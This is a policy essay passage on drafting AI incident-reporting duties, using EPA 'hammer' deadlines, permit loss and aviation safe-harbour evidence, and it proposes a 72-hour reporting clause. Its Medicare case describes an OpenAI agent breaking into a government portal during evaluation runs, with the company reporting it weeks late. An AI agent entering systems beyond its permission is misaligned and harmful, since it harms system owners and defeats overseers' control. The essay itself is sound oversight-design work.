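**A duty should limit who may extend its deadline, and how often.** A 1976 law gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to write its first hazardous waste rules. A federal court extended the deadline four times before refusing, in November 1981, to add two more years, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Illinois v. Gorsuch* (1981). In a later case about landfill pollution, a judge denied the EPA another delay because there was "no guarantee" that the same thing wouldn't happen again in two years, according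 to Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA Delay on Dangerous Landfill Pollution*. In Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Technology Council v. Browner*, the judge accepted the EPA's proposed timetable but rejected the paragraph on extensions as neither fair nor reasonable.

A safe rule lets only the recipient extend a deadline, only once, in writing, before it passes, and by no more than a fixed number of days.

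### Hammer clauses

The tenth decision is what happens if the date passes and nobody acts, and the rule should state it. The US Congress has sometimes used a "hammer", a strict default rule that takes effect on a set date unless an agency has issued its own rule by then. The best-known hammers are in the hazardous waste amendments of 1984, which Congress passed after losing patience with the EPA.

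Congress banned companies from putting hazardous waste in or on the land, one group of wastes at a time, on fixed dates. The EPA could set treatment standards for a waste, and companies could then bury whatever met them. *An Overview of RCRA* (Hill, 1991), written by a lawyer who worked at the agency, explains that if the EPA had no standards ready on the date, nobody could bury that waste, however well they had treated it. Companies had usually gained from the EPA's delays, but under this rule a delay could hurt them badly.

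The amendments also contained weaker hammers and some dates with no hammer, which allows a rough comparison.

| The EPA's task | Due | If the EPA missed the date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for solvents and dioxins | November 1986 | Total ban | On time |
| Standards for liquids containing cyanide, metals and similar wastes | July 1987 | Total ban | On time |
| Standards for the first third of other wastes | August 1988 | "Soft hammer" | Partly late |
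| Standards for the second third | June 1989 | "Soft hammer" | Partly late |
| Standards for the last third and anything left over | May 1990 | Total ban | On time |
| Standards for newly listed wastes | Six months after listing | Nothing | Many late; a lawsuit led to a date of June 1992 |
| Permit rules for some underground tanks | March 1985 | Nothing | Late; a lawsuit followed |

Hill was too generous in writing that the hammers were "indeed effective" and that the EPA issued all of its treatment standards on time. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. WASTE DISPOSAL DEADLINES APPROACHING* reports that the agency missed the dates in 1988 and 1989, and the EPA's 1989 notice set standards for only some of the wastes due that June. For those two dates the law provided a soft hammer, which let companies keep burying the waste and gave them some leeway over how they treated it. The EPA set the remaining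 standards in 1990, when the total ban was about to apply.

The EPA was even later with rules that had no hammer. Its *Final Rule on Land Disposal Restrictions for Newly Listed Wastes* covers wastes listed after November 1984, and the rule's June 1992 date came from a proposed settlement of a lawsuit. The EPA issued the tank rules in July 1986, after missing the deadline given in a judgment printed by Environmental Law Reporter (1986). The claimants in that case partly blamed interference by the White House budget office, and a hammer that applied to the EPA might not have influenced that office.

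This is better evidence than most on the subject, because the same agency did similar work under the same statute, with different consequences for missing deadlines, but it covers only seven tasks. Congress put the most dangerous wastes first, so the EPA had other reasons to hurry with them. Hammers may also have pulled staff away from tasks without them. There is also a small sign that the EPA rushed. In 1989 an appeals court upheld its approach to the standards but told it to explain its reasons more fully.

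The default has to be bad for whoever controls the delay and bearable for everyone else, or lawmakers will cancel it at the last moment, as the EU did with its high-risk AI rules. Congress made its default more bearable by letting the EPA delay the ban on a waste by up to two years if there weren't enough treatment plants for it, and an individual company could get one more. After the May 1990 rule, the EPA gave some companies until May 1992.

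California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report but sets no date by which the state office must set up the means of reporting. The law could fix this gap by providing that, until the office opens its own channel, a report sent to a named state email address counts as filed.

### Fines or loss of permission

A fine requires someone to discover the breach, prove it and choose an amount. The amount can match the seriousness of the breach, but a rich company may treat it as a cost of doing business. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the yearly revenue above which a developer counts as large.

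Congress also tried automatic loss of permission in the 1984 amendments. Existing waste sites had been running on temporary permission while they waited for full permits. The temporary rules were less strict, so owners had little reason to hurry. Congress ended the temporary permission for land disposal sites without requiring the EPA to prove anything. The permission terminated "on November 8, 1985, unless" the owner had applied for a full permit and certified that the site met the rules on groundwater monitoring and financial cover (Code of Federal Regulations, 2000).

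GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors, found that 543 of 1,538 sites certified in time and 995 lost the right to operate. The auditors then looked at 133 sites that had not certified and found that only 23 had kept operating, even though most of the 133 were chosen because the EPA suspected illegal operation.

Officials hesitated to use such a heavy penalty on sites that had certified wrongly. The EPA didn't try to close a site if the violation was minor or technically hard to prove, or if an official had mistakenly told the owner that everything was in order. Losing permission also stopped only new waste from arriving and didn't clean up what was there. The regulations allowed about a year for closing a site properly, but by September 1986, with two months left, 2 of the 458 sites in the three regions the auditors examined had closed. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1991)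 found that 337 of 1,128 sites nationwide had closed by February 1991. Regional officials blamed a staff shortage and said that issuing permits came first because permits had a statutory deadline.

Automatic loss of a permission suits a simple, visible failure, such as a missing certificate. The permission should be narrow enough that officials will let it lapse. A fine is more suitable when the dispute is over whether a report was good enough.

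### The reporting clause, redrafted

With these decisions made, the clause might read:

1. If a developer's agent enters a computer system without the owner's permission, the developer must send a first report to the regulator and the owner within 72 hours.
2. The 72 hours start when any employee, contractor or monitoring program of the developer first records facts that point to the entry, or when an outsider tells the developer of it, whichever is earlier.
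3. The first report must identify the system and state when the agent entered, what it did and what weakness it used. "Not yet known" is an acceptable answer.
4. The developer must send an update every 14 days, and a final report 14 days after its investigation ends or 60 days after the clock starts, whichever is earlier.
5. New facts about the same entry do not move these dates. Entry into another system starts its own clock.
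6. A developer that misses a date still owes the report, and each further 24 hours is a separate breach, punishable by a fine.
7. Only the regulator may extend the date for the final report, once, in writing, before it passes and by up to 30 days. Nobody may extend the date for the first report.
8. The developer must preserve all records of the entry until the regulator accepts the final report.
9. By the fifth of each month, a named executive must certify that the developer has sent every first report that fell due in the previous month. If no certificate arrives, the developer's agents may not use the internet until one does.

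A regulator that has never heard of an incident can't notice that the report is missing. The waste law didn't have this problem, because the EPA knew which sites existed. The monthly certificate deals with it by giving the regulator a document to expect every month, so it can notice when one doesn't arrive. A dishonest executive could still sign a false certificate, so the law would have to punish that separately.

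Rule 9 also needs a power to license agents, which California, New York and Illinois have not created. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests a deposit that could take its place in a voluntary scheme. Developers would pay it before joining and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. A developer that stopped reporting would lose its next repayment without anyone having to sue.

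In the notation used earlier, with time in days, the old and new clauses are:

- **Old:** G (*complete* → *reported*)
- **New:** G (*recorded* → F≤3 *first report*) and G (*recorded* → F≤60 *final report*)

The old formula uses the strictest reading of the duty, under which the developer must report the moment its investigation is complete. The developer can still satisfy the formula forever by never completing the investigation, because an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. In the new formulas, the condition becomes true as soon as somebody at the company writes the facts down.

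The Medicare case shows the difference this makes. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, in Australian time, from documents the government released in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Old clause | New clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | No duty to report yet | No duty to report yet |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has documented the entry | No duty to report yet | Clock starts, at the latest |
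| 15 August | No report | No breach | **Breach at the end of the day** |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | No breach | First report, 25 days late |
| 11 October | | No breach | Last day for the final report |

The documents give no hour for OpenAI's internal record, so this calculation counts the 72 hours from the end of 12 August, which favours the company. If the security team wrote its note earlier, the breach came earlier. In its public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI also said that it should have handled its response better. It published the apology on 28 September, well inside the 60 days, so the new clause would have left it enough time for a careful account.

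The new clause does not cover the 54 days between the break-in and OpenAI's internal record. OpenAI found the break-in by looking back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A separate duty to screen the logs of every run within 30 days, or G (*run* → F≤30 *screened*), would have required OpenAI to check the logs by 19 July. It is hard to know whether screening on that scale would have caught this one break-in.

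OpenAI sent its email of 10 September to an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at Services Australia read it until the next afternoon. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it until nine days after the email was sent. A law should therefore also specify a contact that somebody monitors at all hours, require the recipient to acknowledge the report within a day, and require the developer to telephone if no acknowledgement comes.

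### A standing duty and an instruction to an agent

A typical weak standing duty is "The developer shall take appropriate measures to protect its model weights while they pose a significant risk." The developer decides what is appropriate and when the risk has become insignificant. A stronger version might be:

> The developer must keep every copy of the weights on machines listed with the regulator, and two named people must approve each new copy. This duty ends only when the developer has published the weights or the regulator has confirmed in writing that no copies remain. An independent tester must try to steal a decoy file at least every 90 days. If 90 days pass without a test result, the developer must stop running the model until it has one.

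In notation, the core is "*listed* until *released*", with the weak "until", so the duty continues unless someone confirms that it has ended. The test requirement adds G (F≤90 *tested*) for as long as the model is in use, and permission to run the model stops if nobody produces a test result. If a drafter reverses these defaults, the safeguard expires through neglect.

Instructions to AI agents need the same treatment on a smaller scale. "Watch the server and tell me about any problems once you've worked out the cause" repeats the fault of the original reporting clause. A better instruction is:

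> Check the error log every five minutes until 5 p.m. If the error rate passes 2%, message me within ten minutes of the log entry's timestamp, even if you don't know why. Send the cause, or "unknown", within an hour. Each new alarm has its own ten-minute deadline. Send "nothing to report" at the end of every hour without an alarm.

The rule is G (*alarm* → F≤10 *message*), which means that every alarm must be followed by a message within 10 minutes. The 10 minutes start at the log's timestamp because an agent may otherwise start timing only when it first looks at a clock. A separate program should alert a person if an hour passes with no message of either sort, and the agent's access should end shortly after 5 p.m. unless the operator renews it.

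### Periods that go out of date

Nobody can be sure that 72 hours will still be the right limit in three years. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to carry out California's law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that early AI rules may entrench ineffective policies because the technology changes so quickly, but that waiting leaves society exposed.

The main text of the statute should fix the structure, including the trigger, the clock start and the longstop, and leave the number of hours to a schedule that the regulator may revise. To keep revisions from becoming a way to delay, a change should apply only to incidents that the developer records after it, and the old number should stay in force until the regulator publishes a new one. If the regulator never carries out the review, a slightly outdated deadline still applies, which is far better than none.

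### Early reports that are wrong

Early reports are often wrong. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments. In its first filing with the federal health department, that July, the company put the number of people affected at 500 as a placeholder. The count eventually passed 190 million.

Readers can also mistake a preliminary notice for a conclusion. Listed companies in the United States disclose important cyberattacks under one item of a mandatory form. Some began using that item before deciding whether an attack was important, and in May 2024 an official at the securities regulator asked them to report those attacks under a different item.

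Waiting doesn't reliably produce a better report. The British security company Redscan obtained records of about 180 data breaches that businesses had reported to the country's data regulator in the year before the 72-hour reporting rule took effect. The businesses waited an average of three weeks after discovering a breach to report it, and 91% of their reports still left out important details such as the impact or the dates. The sample is small and selective, and Redscan sells security services, but the records suggest that some of the waiting had little to do with getting the facts right.

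Change Healthcare's placeholder would have done real harm only if the law had let the company leave it uncorrected. The remedy for errors in early reports is to label the first report as preliminary, send it to officials and the affected owner before the public, and not punish honest mistakes that the developer corrects in its next update. NIS2 and the aviation rules show that whole industries can work with staged reports, but not how much harm the early stage prevents, because nobody has compared them with a similar system that lacks it.

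### Safe harbours for people who report early

The most serious objection to a strict duty is that it encourages companies not to look for problems. If the deadline is counted from when somebody records the facts, a cautious manager may tell staff to write less down. The "reasonable diligence" test from health privacy law helps, as does a duty to screen logs, but neither removes the fear of punishment.

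Aviation has long given pilots a reason to report mistakes promptly. Since 1976 the US space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. The aviation regulator will waive a pilot's fine or suspension if the pilot reported the violation to NASA within ten days of committing it, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or pilots with another violation in the past five years. NASA has received more than two million reports, but nobody knows how many it would have received without the waiver.

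A 2001 change to Danish law comes closer to a test. It protected air traffic controllers from punishment if they reported an incident within 72 hours, kept their reports confidential, and allowed penalties for those who failed to report. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50, and it is very unlikely that the incidents themselves had tripled. Because the three measures took effect together, their separate effects are unknown.

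Controllers and pilots report their own errors as individuals, whereas an AI developer has shareholders, lawyers and competitors. Immunity from one regulator may not reassure a developer much if customers can still sue. IAPS proposes protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. If courts read that protection broadly, victims could be left to bear the loss. A narrower protection would stop regulators and claimants from using the first report as evidence but let them prove the incident in other ways. The evidence from aviation supports trying this, and GovAI's suggestion of a trial scheme is sensible given how little anyone knows about its effect on companies.

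A regulator also shouldn't rely entirely on developers to be open. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. A developer has less to gain from keeping quiet if it knows that a victim or an employee may report first.

The protection should cover only developers that file their first report within 72 hours. That limit gives a company's lawyers a reason to want the report sent on time.
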